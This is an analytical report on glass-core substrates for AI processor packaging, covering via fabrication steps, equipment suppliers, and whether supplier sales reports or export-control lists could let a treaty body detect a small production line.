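Electrochemical discharge and sandblasting are the cheapest and least useful methods. In electrochemical discharge, a charged tool sits in an alkaline solution, and sparks jump through the hydrogen film that forms around it and melt the glass. The heat damages a zone 48 to 87 microns wide around each hole. Sandblasting shoots abrasive grains through a mask and cannot make holes much deeper than they are wide. Through an 800-micron core, it would leave holes at least 400 microns across, with small cracks in the walls. Both methods still have uses in sensors and prototypes.

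### Cleaning the holes

Freshly etched glass attracts water, but it picks up organic molecules from the air and becomes water-repellent. A wash then fails inside the narrow holes, where it is needed most. The pressure that draws liquid into a hole is 2σ cos θ / r, where σ is the liquid's surface tension, r is the hole's radius, and θ is the angle at which a drop meets the wall. On clean glass, θ is near zero and the pressure is high. When θ exceeds 90 degrees, the pressure becomes negative and keeps water out.

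Nishiza, Horie and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Surface Tension of Cleaning Solutions on the Cleanability*, tested this on Eagle XG with holes 60 microns wide. Before washing, the contact angle was 20 degrees on the outer surface and 53 degrees inside the holes. Every solution they tried cleaned the outside, but only those with low surface tension also brought the angle inside down to 3 or 4 degrees. They then coated some 20-micron holes with copper. Without washing, the film had voids and was 100 to 260 nanometres thick. After the best wash, it had no visible voids and was 90 to 100 nanometres thick. They ran the copper test only once for each condition, and they work for the company that developed the solution, so the result is suggestive at most. The washing equipment is ordinary, a heated ultrasonic tank and a rinse.

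### Why the seed metal thins out

Copper electroplating needs a conductive surface, but glass is an insulator, and copper sticks poorly to it. Makers therefore first put down an adhesion layer, often titanium, and then a thin seed layer of copper.

The common method is sputtering, in which ions knock metal atoms off a target inside a vacuum chamber. The atoms fly in nearly straight lines, so a point on the wall of a hole collects only atoms that come in through the mouth. The deeper the point, the smaller the mouth looks from there, and the more the arriving atoms graze the wall instead of hitting it squarely. For a straight hole, with atoms arriving evenly from all directions and sticking where they land, the wall receives this fraction of what the panel's face receives:

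(x² + ½) / √(x² + 1) − x

Here x is the depth divided by the width of the hole. If the face gets 1 micron of copper, the wall gets about 61 nanometres one hole-width down, 12 nanometres at two widths and 2 nanometres at four. In an 800-micron core with 100-micron holes, four widths down is the middle, and at the far end, eight widths down, the film would be about one atom thick. Real chambers differ from this calculation, but the thinning explains why makers coat the panel from both sides.

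The sloping walls of an hourglass-shaped hole catch more of the incoming metal, but the metal can't reach the wall below the waist until the panel is turned over. Nimbalkar and colleagues describe a test that began with 1 micron of sputtered copper and ended with an even 7.7-micron lining. The holes were easy to coat because they were wide for their depth, measuring 220 microns at the mouth and 120 at the waist in 500-micron glass.

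Circuit-board makers instead use electroless plating, in which a liquid deposits copper on a palladium catalyst without an electric current. Best, in *The Long Climb*, calls the version used in resin cores "decades-old". The liquid can coat surfaces that atoms travelling in straight lines would miss. But the copper sticks weakly to smooth glass, and gas bubbles can leave bare patches. One commercial remedy is a metal-oxide primer 20 to 40 nanometres thick, which Nimbalkar and colleagues report works in holes up to five times as deep as they are wide. Atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, covers deep holes best, but it is slow and the machines are expensive.

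### Plating, voids and seams

To fill the holes, the maker hangs the panel in a copper solution and passes a current through the seed layer. Copper grows fastest at the rim of each hole because the current concentrates there and fresh copper ions reach it more easily than the depths. The mouth therefore tends to close first and trap an empty space, called a void. Even when the mouth stays open, the copper growing inward from opposite walls can meet without fully joining, which leaves a seam. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Integration and Reliability Challenges of Through-Glass Vias for Glass-Based Advanced Packaging*, point out that a seam may look harmless at first and later start a crack.

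Filling the holes with metal can leave voids, as a German group that builds ion traps for quantum computers found on a line much smaller than a packaging plant. In *Void-Free Through-Glass Vias for Multilayer Surface-Electrode Ion Traps*, Iseke, Stupp and colleagues (2026) etched 75-micron holes through 3-inch wafers of fused silica 380 microns thick and filled them with gold. In straight holes, the gold sealed the openings before the holes were full and left large voids below.

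Their answer was to give the lower end of each hole a sloping rim and a narrow neck that the sputtered seed could not get past. The gold first closed the neck and then grew upward as a solid plug, under a constant current and without special chemicals. On three wafers, 98.9 to 99.8% of the tested holes conducted properly, but 15 to 38% of the chips failed because each had 141 tested holes and all of them had to work. A processor substrate has many thousands of holes, although most of its power and ground holes have neighbours that could take over.

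Plants that fill holes with copper also add chemicals that slow growth at the rim and speed it up lower down, or reverse the current at intervals to dissolve excess copper. Reversing the current is slower and needs its own equipment and settings. The hourglass shape becomes an advantage at this stage, because if the copper closes the waist first, it leaves two shallow cups that fill outward from the middle. Park and colleagues describe a group that filled holes this way without additives. This method needs a continuous seed at the waist, where sputtering deposits the least.

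A maker can also plate copper only on the walls of the hole and fill the rest with polymer. This uses less copper, which reduces the stress on the glass when the package heats up, but it adds several steps.

### What copper paste trades away

Filling the holes with copper paste avoids electroplating. Workers press a mixture of copper particles and binder into the holes and heat it until the particles fuse. This takes simpler equipment than electroplating. The filling is also softer than solid copper, so it may crack the glass less.

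Paste conducts worse than solid copper because current has to cross thousands of small contacts between particles. It is also less reliable. It shrinks as it cures, which can open voids or pull it off the wall of the hole, and heat and damp can raise its resistance over time. Park and colleagues consider paste an option for some products but solid copper the better choice where currents are high.

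The paste's higher resistance may not matter much by itself. A solid copper post 100 microns wide and 800 microns long has a resistance of about 1.7 thousandths of an ohm. If 5,000 such posts shared 1,000 amperes, the voltage would drop by about a third of a millivolt across each. With paste of five times the resistance, the drop would be under 2 millivolts, from a supply of nearly 1 volt. Poor contact in some holes is a more serious problem, because more current then flows through the others and heats them.

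### Polishing and building up

Heating the filled panel relaxes the copper and makes it bulge out of the holes. Nimbalkar and colleagues report a permanent bulge of about 1.3 microns after heating to 400 °C, which is enough to disturb fine wiring above it. A maker can heat the panel before polishing so that most of the bulge appears early.

Polishing with a pad and a chemical slurry then removes the extra copper. Copper is much softer than glass, so the pad can hollow out the tops of the vias or scratch the surface around them. Chip plants have polished round wafers this way for decades, but a thin glass rectangle half a metre across needs a larger machine and gentler handling.

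The build-up layers need the same laminators, via lasers and plating lines as on a resin core, but the plant has to treat glass panels more gently. Tom's Hardware mentions new films that cure below 180 °C, which puts less stress on the glass. According to LPKF's *Glass Core Substrates for Advanced Packaging*, opening pads or repairing wiring can start microcracks that spread later. Sony engineers cited in Semiconductor Engineering say the conventional route needs extensive equipment changes to keep the panels from breaking.

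Sony's alternative is to cut the glass into separate cores before the build-up and set the pieces in a frame of copper-clad resin. The frame protects the glass edges, and the final cut goes through resin instead of glass. This would probably let a substrate plant use more of its existing machines unmodified, though Sony has not yet shown that the method works with the finest wiring.

### Cutting and inspecting

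In the conventional route, a saw or laser cuts the finished panel into substrates. The build-up layers shrink more than the glass as they cool from curing, so they pull on it, most strongly at a fresh edge. If the cut has left a tiny flaw there, the sheet can split through its thickness, a failure called SeWaRe, from a Japanese expression for a split back. Engineers at Disco, a maker of dicing saws, found that blades chipped the edges more than lasers did but left them smoother. Stripping the build-up film back from the line of the cut stopped the splitting. Coating the edge also helps, and Tom's Hardware reports that it cuts edge stress from 95 to 49 megapascals.

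Inspection takes place throughout the process, and the narrow waist of each hole is the hardest part to see. A camera above the panel can image only the openings, and cutting a sample open destroys it. Lee, Hugonnet and Park (2026), in *Nondestructive 3D Metrology of Through-Glass Via Geometry and Internal Wall Texture*, filled empty holes with oil that bends light almost as the glass does, then reconstructed their shape from images taken under changing light. Across 192 holes, the average wall roughness was 0.27 microns in a 150-micron sheet and 0.84 microns in a 500-micron one. LPKF claims less than 0.1 micron for its own process. The holes in the study came from another supplier and the two roughness measures may differ, so the results don't refute LPKF's claim, but they suggest that purchased holes can be much rougher than the best advertised figure. Park is affiliated with Tomocube,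 which makes the microscope used in the study.

After plating, only X-rays or a cut sample can reveal a void. An electrical test finds vias that don't conduct, but a via with a seam usually passes.

### Which machines are specific to glass cores?

Almost every machine on the line works on a principle that other industries also use. The consultancy IDTechEx expects glass packaging to combine the skills of circuit-board makers, display makers and chip-assembly contractors. The laser step has the widest range of uses. *Ultra-high-precision fused silica micro-hole machining via spherical aberration-assisted filamentation* (2025) cites work on LIDE masks for making OLED displays, and Zhang and colleagues list glass vias in pressure sensors, motion sensors and radio filters. The same laser can cut glass to shape and hollow out cavities.

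Panel size and glass thickness help identify which machines are for packaging. Many sensor makers work on round wafers, and much of their glass is thinner than a core. A laser that marks 800-micron glass across a half-metre panel, or a polisher that takes such a panel with copper in its holes, has few likely uses outside packaging, although glass interposers and some displays would need similar machines. The table lists a machine as specific if packaging is its main use at this panel size, and as common if factories in the other industries already run something similar.

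| Step | Main machine | Characteristic defect | Specific or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the bare sheet | Laser scanner | Missed scratch, crack or inclusion | Common: displays |
| Marking the holes | Ultrafast laser with a long focus | Missing hole, microcrack | Specific at this size and thickness; smaller versions serve displays and sensors |
| Etching the holes | Acid or alkaline bath with waste treatment | Narrow waist, uneven width | Common: displays and sensors |
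| Cleaning | Ultrasonic tank and rinse | Dirt left inside the hole | Common: all three industries |
| Seed layer by sputtering | Vacuum coater | Metal too thin at the waist | Common: displays and sensors |
| Seed layer by liquid | Electroless copper line | Bare patches, weak grip | Common: circuit boards, apart from the glass primer |
| Filling with copper | Plating line, often with reversing current | Void, seam | Common: circuit boards |
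| Filling with paste | Paste press and oven | Shrinkage, high resistance | Common: circuit boards |
| Polishing | Chemical-mechanical polisher for panels | Hollowed copper, scratches | Specific at this size |
| Build-up layers | Laminator, via laser, exposure tool, plating line | Misaligned layers | Common: circuit boards, with gentler handling |
| Cutting | Dicing saw or laser | Split or chipped edge | Common: displays and sensors |
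| Final checks | X-ray, optical and electrical testers | Hidden void or seam | Common: circuit boards and sensors |

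## Who supplies the glass, lasers and plating, and could any of them act as a checkpoint?

If the companies that equip a glass-core line reported their sales to a treaty body, inspectors could learn of the line before it shipped anything. These reports would be most useful for items that few companies sell and few kinds of factory buy, and that one line needs in large enough amounts to stand out from ordinary orders. EUV lithography machines come close to meeting these conditions, since ASML is the only seller and only advanced chip plants buy them. No input to a glass core meets them as well, though some come closer than others.

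### Bare glass and drilled glass

The obvious suppliers of glass sheet outside China are Corning in the United States, AGC and Nippon Electric Glass in Japan, and Schott in Germany. The first three make most of the world's display glass, and all four have announced products for chip packaging. Chinese companies such as Irico also melt display glass, but most of the Chinese firms that appear in news about glass substrates thin, drill or coat sheets that others have melted. LEDinside's *18 Chinese Enterprises Accelerate Positions in Glass Core Substrate Market*, a supply-chain map from the TrendForce group, places these processors one step after the glass makers.

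Glass is a poor checkpoint mainly because a small line needs so little of it. A dozen panels, about 3 square metres of glass in total, could yield a few hundred substrates. A single large display factory can use tens of thousands of sheets a month, each about 2.2 by 2.5 metres and big enough for 16 such panels.

An order for glass made for packaging would be more revealing, because few factories outside packaging have a reason to buy half-metre panels that are as thick as a core and have the higher thermal expansion that core makers prefer. But most core makers use display glass anyway, so a lack of such orders would be weak evidence that no one is making cores.

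Corning's ties to Chinese companies make its shipments even harder to interpret. In May 2026, according to LEDinside, Corning signed a three-year memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that is usually not a contract, with BOE, China's largest display maker. It sets up a joint task force on optical links that use tiny LEDs and on glass for co-packaged optics, which puts the parts that convert electrical signals to light inside the chip's package. Neither subject is glass cores for AI processors, and LEDinside describes no commitment to supply glass. But BOE is separately developing glass cores on a pilot line, so a shipment from Corning to BOE could be meant for screens, optics or cores. Another Chinese display maker, TCL CSOT, has begun technical exchanges with Corning on packaging substrates. *Corning sees CPO, glass core as new semiconductor battlegrounds* (Kuo, 2026) reports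 that Corning wants a larger role in both glass cores and optics.

Glass makers may soon sell panels with the holes already drilled. In its half-year results, LPKF (2026) reported an order for a LIDE machine from an unnamed leading specialty glass manufacturer that wants to qualify as a packaging supplier. In 2024, Nippon Electric Glass announced a core made of glass mixed with ceramic, which an ordinary carbon dioxide laser can drill without cracking it. LPKF also drills glass for customers at its Vitrion plant in Garbsen, and its *Quarterly Report* (2025) describes this work as growing into a business in small production runs. Customers who buy drilled glass would not appear in records of laser sales. If suppliers also had to report drilled panels, inspectors would learn more from those reports than from reports on bare glass, because a half-metre panel with thousands of fine holes has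 few uses outside packaging.

### Is LPKF a bottleneck?

LPKF's announcements can give the impression that the company dominates glass processing as ASML dominates lithography. It holds patents on LIDE, and LPKF (2025) announced additional protection in Korea, where Samsung and SK are based. LPKF (2024) reported that customers had installed dozens of its machines worldwide by May 2024. Quartr's *LPKF Laser & Electronics (LPK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) repeats the company's claim that over 80% of customers had chosen its equipment for their prototype lines.

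The 80% figure covers only prototype lines as of late 2025, and it is unclear which customers LPKF was counting. Most of LPKF's business is in solar cells, circuit boards and plastic welding. The company has about 700 employees, and it lost €14.1 million before interest and tax on revenue of €36.5 million in the first half of 2026. In October, IT-Times' *LPKF im Fokus* (2026) reported another fall in revenue and problems in both advanced packaging and solar.

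LPKF's publicly known orders show what a sales report would look like. In December 2024, a customer ordered several LIDE machines to mass-produce displays, according to I-Connect007. Penn State University ordered one in 2026 to demonstrate glass substrates for industry. In September 2026, a leading Asian packaging manufacturer signed a letter of intent to use LPKF machines as it ramps up production, according to LPKF's *Führender asiatischer Hersteller von Advanced Semiconductor Packaging entscheidet sich für Glasbearbeitungsanlagen* (2026). In November, an Asian component maker placed an order worth several million euros, with delivery running into early 2027. Evertiq's *LPKF secures new order for LIDE systems in advanced chip packaging* (2026) reports that these machines will make glass parts for co-packaged optics. The two Asian customers may be the same company, since LPKF named neither.

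A screen maker, a university, a glass company and an optics supplier have all bought the same type of machine, and none of those sales would by itself suggest an AI packaging line. But the list of buyers is short, and an order of several million euros for more than one machine suggests that each costs at least several hundred thousand euros, and probably more. A treaty body could look into a few dozen sales of that size one at a time.

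LPKF's patents offer less protection than they seem to. The company can sue commercial rivals in countries whose courts enforce the patents, but a government building a line for its own use would have little reason to worry about a lawsuit. To get a patent, LPKF also has to publish how the method works.

### The Chinese laser makers

Chinese companies already sell comparable machines. LEDinside reports that DR Laser, which began work on glass vias in 2019, offers laser-assisted chemical etching for both wafers and panels. It ships its panel machines in volume, and in early 2026 it won export orders and repeat orders from packaging companies abroad. Hymson sells machines for both the laser step and the etching step, and LEDinside reports that a large, unnamed North American computing company has certified it as a supplier. Han's Laser, one of China's biggest laser companies, had begun delivering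 Chinese-made drilling machines for glass by January 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Glass Substrate* (2026).

Most of this comes from the sellers and reaches the trade press through Chinese financial and industry media. None of the accounts includes measurements of holes made on a customer's production line. The repeat orders are the most persuasive evidence, because a packaging company would be unlikely to buy a second machine if the first had cracked its glass.

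The hole sizes that Chinese firms advertise are less useful. LEDinside credits WG Tech, a glass processor, with holes of 5 microns or less and depth-to-width ratios of up to 100:1, twice the best ratio that LPKF claims. TrendForce's *China Advances TGV Glass Substrate Tech* (2025) gives 1 micron and 150:1 for Guangdong Fozhixin, a packaging company. If both of Fozhixin's figures describe the same hole, it is 150 microns deep, less than a fifth the thickness of the core in Intel's sample. WG Tech's figures together give a depth of half a millimetre, still less than the thickness of most cores. A small line would not need ratios this high, and Chinese suppliers very probably reach the more usual 10:1.

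Competition is also growing outside China. Trumpf, a German laser company far larger than LPKF, presented its plans for drilling glass substrates at a trade fair in China in September 2026, according to *Trumpf eyes glass as AI demand drives packaging innovation* (Hess, 2026). Intel has invested in 3D Glass Solutions, an American company known for photosensitive glass, which needs no ultrafast laser.

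LPKF is the best-known supplier of these machines, and perhaps still the leading one, but it is not a bottleneck. A Chinese packaging company could buy them from a domestic supplier. DR Laser exports, so a company in a third country could also buy from it instead of LPKF, and a reporting rule that covered only Western suppliers would miss part of the market.

### Laser sources

A treaty body could instead track the lasers inside the machines, but it would have to track many more units. AZoOptics' *As AI's Next Generation of Chips Depends on Glass* (2026) reports an estimate that the world could make about 9,600 industrial femtosecond lasers in 2025 and that about 7,280 were sold. Femtosecond lasers fire pulses lasting quadrillionths of a second. These figures presumably exclude the lasers with slightly longer pulses that LIDE can use.

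A press release from LITILIT, a Lithuanian laser maker, presents laser capacity as a bottleneck for glass. The company benefits from that impression because it has just opened a factory for up to 3,000 lasers a year. By its own figures, about a quarter of the world's capacity went unused in 2025. Its chief executive, Nikolajus Gavrilinas, says that "making one good hole in glass is not the hard part" and that the challenge is making billions of them quickly and cheaply. That challenge is serious for Intel or Samsung but would hardly affect a line that needs a dozen panels.

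The same lasers are used to cut phone screens, make medical stents and perform eye surgery, so inspectors would learn nothing from one more sale among 7,000 unless the buyer was unusual. A complete machine built for half-metre panels is easier to recognise.

### Companies that do everything themselves

A machine that a company builds for itself would not appear in sales reports. WG Tech developed its combined laser and etching process in-house. LEDinside says that WG Tech's Wuhan plant has the first production line for multilayer glass circuit boards, with a planned capacity of 100,000 square metres a year, but so far ships only small batches of samples for optical modules. If WG Tech also assembled its own machines, the only sales to report would be of lasers, motion stages and tanks.

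Other Chinese companies are building most of the supply chain at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *China moves into manufacturing disruptive new semiconductor glass substrates* lists the display makers BOE and Visionox, the circuit-board maker AKM Meadville, and Yuntian, a packaging company that has entered Huawei's supply chain. Huawei designs AI processors, so Yuntian's glass programme is the one in this group most likely to worry a treaty body. Yuntian, which TrendForce calls Sky Semiconductor, has reportedly shipped more than 20,000 units of its wafer-level glass products and says it mastered a glass interposer in 2024.

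TrendForce's analysts caution that display makers understand glass but would have to buy new semiconductor-grade tools, pass stricter reliability tests and wait through long customer approvals to move into packaging. If they are right, inspectors could look for those tool purchases as a sign that a display maker was moving into AI packaging. But the analysts are describing a company that must satisfy a demanding customer at a competitive price. A government ordering a few hundred packages could accept worse results from older machines.

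### What Intel and Lens Technology agreed

Lens Technology, a Chinese company best known for phone glass, is an example of how widely the skills are shared. Its showroom in Changsha displays a hand-sized glass substrate full of microscopic holes alongside foldable phone screens, hard-disk parts and solar panels for spacecraft (China Daily, 2026). Lens says it developed the substrate itself.

In July 2026, Lens and Intel announced an arrangement that news reports have described quite differently. Intel called it a "strategic collaboration" through which the companies would "explore opportunities". LEDinside called it a strategic partnership, while Tang (2026), in *China's Lens Technology, Intel Join Forces on Next-Gen Glass Packaging*, described a memorandum to promote the technology jointly. The Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網 reported in *Intel與藍思科技攜手布局玻璃基板TGV 瞄準AI先進封裝* (2026) that the two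 would jointly develop the hole-making, metal-filling and wiring processes, with Intel supplying design rules. Investors cited in TrendForce's *China's Lens, BOE Advance Glass Substrates* (2026) expected mass production as early as the second half of 2027.

According to Lens Technology's notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *Entering into the Memorandum of Understanding with Intel Corporation*, dated 24 July 2026, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Lens signed a one-year, extendable memorandum with Intel. Glass vias are the "primary focus of their discussions", and the companies "may discuss and evaluate" working together on holes, laser processing, metal filling and wiring. Intel may provide sample designs, manufacturing advice and test methods, but only under separate written agreements, and any validation or volume production would need another agreement. The binding parts cover matters such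 as confidentiality, intellectual property and disputes. Lens warns shareholders that there may be no further agreement.

The arrangement is an early round of talks under a largely non-binding memorandum. Calling it a partnership would be too strong, and nothing in the notice supports a production date.

According to the notice, Lens has pilot lines and has begun trial production of samples. Some customers have moved from a preliminary proof of concept to technical testing, but the business has had no substantive effect on Lens's results. The Taiwanese report adds that samples reached "zero ppm" defects in early tests and that a 30,000-square-metre glass-substrate site should open by the end of the year. The defect claim is the company's own, does not appear in the notice, and means little without knowing how many samples were tested and which test they passed.

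For a treaty body, the most important thing Intel could give Lens is knowledge, such as design rules and test methods. This could save Lens a good deal of trial and error, and it would not appear in a report of equipment sales.

### Baths, coaters and plating lines

The steps after the laser use equipment that has many other buyers. Display makers already thin their screens in acid, and Yield Engineering Systems in the United States and Hymson in China both sell etching equipment for vias. There is already a small control on the acid, because the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on ingredients for chemical weapons, lists hydrogen fluoride, the basis of hydrofluoric acid. But refineries, chip plants and glass workshops all use it, and a line can etch with potassium hydroxide instead.

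Several large companies sell vacuum coaters for the seed metal, including Applied Materials in the United States and ULVAC in Japan, and display factories routinely run large ones. Circuit-board makers can buy plating lines from many suppliers in Asia and Europe. The supply of chemical additives that help copper fill deep holes without voids is narrower, since a handful of specialist companies sell the best mixtures. But plants can fill holes without them, so a shortage would be more likely to lower yield than to stop production.

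Experience is probably the scarce input in these steps. LPKF (2026) told investors in April that the timing of volume production depends on customers qualifying the steps after hole-making, not on LIDE. This view suits LPKF, which sells the hole-making step, but it fits the known trouble with voids, polishing and cracked edges. Inspectors cannot measure experience from orders, though they could ask which plating and polishing engineers a company has hired.

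### Build-up film

Build-up film has the most concentrated supply of any material in the package, though it is not specific to glass-core substrates. Industry estimates usually give Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, more than 90% of the market. Sekisui Chemical, also Japanese, sells a rival film, and companies in Taiwan and China are trying to enter. By number of suppliers, film is a much tighter constraint than glass.

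The quantity of insulating film a buyer orders would be a weak checkpoint, because a small production run needs little of it. Intel's sample had ten wiring layers on each side of the core, so a similar design would need about 20 layers of film. A dozen panels would use about 63 square metres, or some 125 metres from a roll half a metre wide. Processors for PCs and servers use the same film in very large volumes, and China's existing substrate makers buy it for ordinary products.

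Even so, Ajinomoto's records could be useful. Substrate factories are almost the only customers for this film, so the list of buyers is nearly a list of the companies that can build a fine substrate. A buyer with no known product would stand out, though an extra roll bought by an established maker would not. The film is a partly cured resin that needs cold storage and has a limited shelf life, so a line has to keep buying it. Resin-core packages also need the film, so sales reports would not reveal whether a line used glass. They would cover resin-core lines too, which would help a treaty body because the easier ways around a silicon interposer mostly use resin cores.

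### Which sales reports would be informative?

The table gives estimates for a line making a few hundred substrates. The ratings in the last column assume that suppliers report honestly.

| Input | How concentrated is supply? | Other large users | What the line would buy | Value of a sales report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare glass | Moderate: four main firms, plus Chinese display-glass makers | Displays | About 3 square metres | Very low |
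| Glass with finished holes | High for now, but more firms are entering | Optics, sensors | About a dozen panels | High |
| Ultrafast laser sources | Low | Phones, medicine, cars | One or two | Very low |
| Complete panel machines for making holes | Moderate: LPKF, at least three Chinese firms, Trumpf entering | Displays, optics, research | One | Fairly high |
| Etching baths and chemicals | Low | Displays, sensors, chip plants | One or two baths | Low |
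| Seed-metal coaters | Low to moderate | Displays, solar cells | One | Low |
| Copper plating lines | Low | Circuit boards | One | Low |
| Build-up film | Very high: one dominant firm | PC and server processors | About 63 square metres, bought repeatedly | Fairly high for new customers, low for existing ones |

Even the better reports are weaker evidence when the supplier and buyer are in the same country. If LPKF reports a sale to a Chinese company, inspectors have evidence that doesn't come from the Chinese government, but a DR Laser report of a sale within China is only as good as China's willingness to make DR Laser report. China also has the most complete set of suppliers and the strongest reason to want another packaging route. Reports from Chinese toolmakers would be most useful for checking exports to third countries, which the parties to a treaty led by the United States and China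 might well want to monitor.

According to LPKF's 2025 report, many major chip makers, particularly in Asia, already had pilot plants or individual machines. To find this equipment, a treaty body would need suppliers to disclose past orders as well as new sales, and would have to track resold machines.

The list of machine sales is short now but will probably grow. LPKF now estimates that the market for the packaging processes it sells could reach €1.7 billion by 2030, more than three times its previous estimate. According to AZoOptics, SEMI projects that the market for glass cores will grow by 67.2% a year from 2028 to 2040, which would multiply it nearly 480 times from a very small start. Both LPKF and SEMI have an interest in the market growing. If their forecasts are even partly right, buying a panel laser would draw attention in 2026 but be ordinary in the 2030s, so suppliers' past sales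 records will be easiest to collect and check while there are only a few dozen machines to trace.

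## Would a list of tracked tools include a glass-core line?

A treaty body could collect sales records only for machines that its registry covered. The closest equivalents today are the export-control lists that governments use to decide which chipmaking tools need a licence. Hardly any entry on those lists covers machines specific to a glass-core line. A treaty could use different wording, but its drafters would probably start from lists that exporters and customs officers already know.

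### Three ways to write a registry

The simplest registry would name machines, such as LPKF's LIDE systems, so a supplier could check a model number in a minute. But the list would miss any machine its drafters had not heard of, including one that a company built for itself. It would also go out of date quickly as new suppliers enter the market.

A registry could instead define tools by what they can do, for example by covering any machine that can make holes at least five times as deep as they are wide in glass at least half a millimetre thick. That would apply equally to LPKF, its Chinese rivals and home-built machines. But a rule about drilling or depth-to-width ratio could miss LIDE, because the laser only marks the glass and an ordinary bath opens the hole. It would be safer to cover lasers that mark or drill glass of a given thickness and leave the bath out.

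The thresholds also affect which tools the list would cover. Raising the ratio to 10:1 would exclude carbon dioxide lasers, which might still be good enough for a small line. A minimum panel size would spare most sensor makers from reporting, but a minimum of half a metre would also exclude machines that handle 300 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has room for seven substrates the size of the one Intel showed in January 2026, so 43 wafers would be enough for 300 substrates if none broke.

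The third option, which the MIRI draft takes, is to cover any equipment used to make a particular product, such as packages for AI processors. This wording applies to every machine on the line, including the plating baths, whether the core is glass or resin. But the seller of a general-purpose machine often can't know what the buyer will make with it, and the machine could move in and out of the registry as the factory's orders changed.

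American export law has already run into this problem. It restricts sales to plants that make advanced chips, and exporters asked the government which plants those were. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, came with a longer Entity List, the official list of restricted foreign buyers, and added eight warning signs for exporters. To build a registry based on products, someone would have to find out who was making them, which is what inspectors would hope to learn from the registry.

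The table compares the first two designs. It omits the product rule, which would cover every row once someone knew what the line made.

| Machine | Would a list of named machines catch it? | Would a rule about capability catch it? | Who else would have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser for glass panels | Yes, unless it is new or home-built | Yes, if the rule covers marking as well as drilling | Some display and optics makers |
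| Etching bath | Unlikely | Hardly, since its capability is ordinary | Display, sensor and chip plants |
| Seed-metal coater | Unlikely | Only by panel size | Most display makers |
| Copper plating line | Possibly | Yes, by hole depth and panel size | Many circuit-board makers |
| Panel polisher | Yes, since there are few models | Yes, by panel size | Few |
| Exposure tool for panels | Possibly | Yes, by line width and panel size | Makers of displays and ordinary substrates |
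| Die bonder | Possibly | Yes, by placement accuracy | Most chip-packaging plants |

### What the export-control lists cover

Governments use export-control lists to keep certain goods from certain buyers, while a registry would record where tools are. A tool may be absent from an export-control list because no one saw a reason to deny it to buyers, and a treaty body could still want to know where it is.

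The main US list is the Commerce Control List, whose category 3B covers equipment for making and testing chips. The December 2024 rule, which rewrote much of that category, is aimed at advanced chips, meaning the 16/14-nanometre generation or later for logic. One entry bears directly on packaging because it covers machines that etch through-silicon vias, the holes used in silicon interposers and HBM. An etcher is covered if it cuts silicon faster than 7 microns a minute, keeps the depth even to within 2% across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. A machine that cut 6 microns a minute would not be covered even if it met the other two conditions, although it would need only 17 minutes instead of 14 to etch a hole 100 microns deep.

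The thresholds are set for the tools that large factories buy, and another new entry, 3B994, applies only to equipment designed for volume production. These limits suit a government trying to hold back a rival's chip industry, but a treaty concerned with a few hundred packages would need much lower thresholds.

None of the entries mentions making holes in glass or plating copper onto panels. Several cover functions that a glass-core line also needs, but only for wafers. Entry 3B991 covers certain sputtering machines that can transfer wafers in a vacuum, exposure tools for wafer production that print patterns finer than 2.5 microns, and some machines for finishing wafer surfaces. A half-metre sheet of glass is not a wafer in the ordinary sense, so a plant that made glass interposers on round wafers would be more likely to own listed equipment than one that made glass cores on panels.

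Some machines used later in the production line are listed. Entry 3B991 includes die bonders designed for packages that combine several components, if they place parts to better than 10 microns. Entry 3B992 includes many chip testers. Both entries carry the lightest controls, which on their own require a licence for only a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

Since the December 2024 rule, foreign-made equipment that fits the same entries can need a US licence if it is going to certain Chinese companies and contains even one integrated circuit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that American tools helped to make the circuit. The rule does not cover a glass laser from LPKF, because the laser fits none of the entries and because the rule generally exempts exports from Germany and other countries with their own controls. The limits on American-made machines are stricter,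 since the licence requirement for a company on the Entity List usually covers any American product. It could therefore stop the sale of a coater or an etching bath that has no entry of its own.

Other governments' lists also concentrate on making dies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, covers lithography masks and tools for crystal growth, ion implantation and fine lithography. The European Union bases its list largely on Wassenaar's and added more etching and deposition equipment in 2025. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Wassenaar also has a category for powerful lasers, so a seller might need a licence for the laser inside a glass machine even if the machine itself isn't listed. But marking holes doesn't take much power. A laser firing 5,000 half-millijoule pulses a second would deliver 2.5 watts, which is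 modest for an industrial machine.

| List | Making holes in glass | Copper plating on panels | Lithography on panels | Version compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US entries for advanced chipmaking (3B001, 3B993, 3B994) | No | No | No | December 2024 |
| US entries with lighter controls (3B991, 3B992) | No | No | No, only on wafers | December 2024 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | 2025 |
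| European Union | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | 2025 |
| Japan | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | 2023 additions |

Governments revise these lists often, and a later amendment could have added glass tools by late 2026. The gap would be easy to close because adding "or panels" to a few existing entries would cover the coaters, polishers and exposure tools.

### Controls on the finished chip

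The United States also controls AI chips by their performance, regardless of which machines made them. The measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China and some other countries. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000.

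Since December 2024, HBM has had its own limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package area. An HBM3E stack that moved 1,200 gigabytes a second and measured 11 mm on a side would reach about 10. SPHBM4 would also exceed the limit, since it moves as much data as HBM4. Under these definitions, a processor on a glass core counts the same as one on resin.

A die is harder to classify before it is packaged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a customer could exploit this by ordering a die with slightly fewer transistors than would alert the foundry, then paying another company to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limit. The rule therefore makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic die is a controlled AI chip unless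 they can show otherwise.

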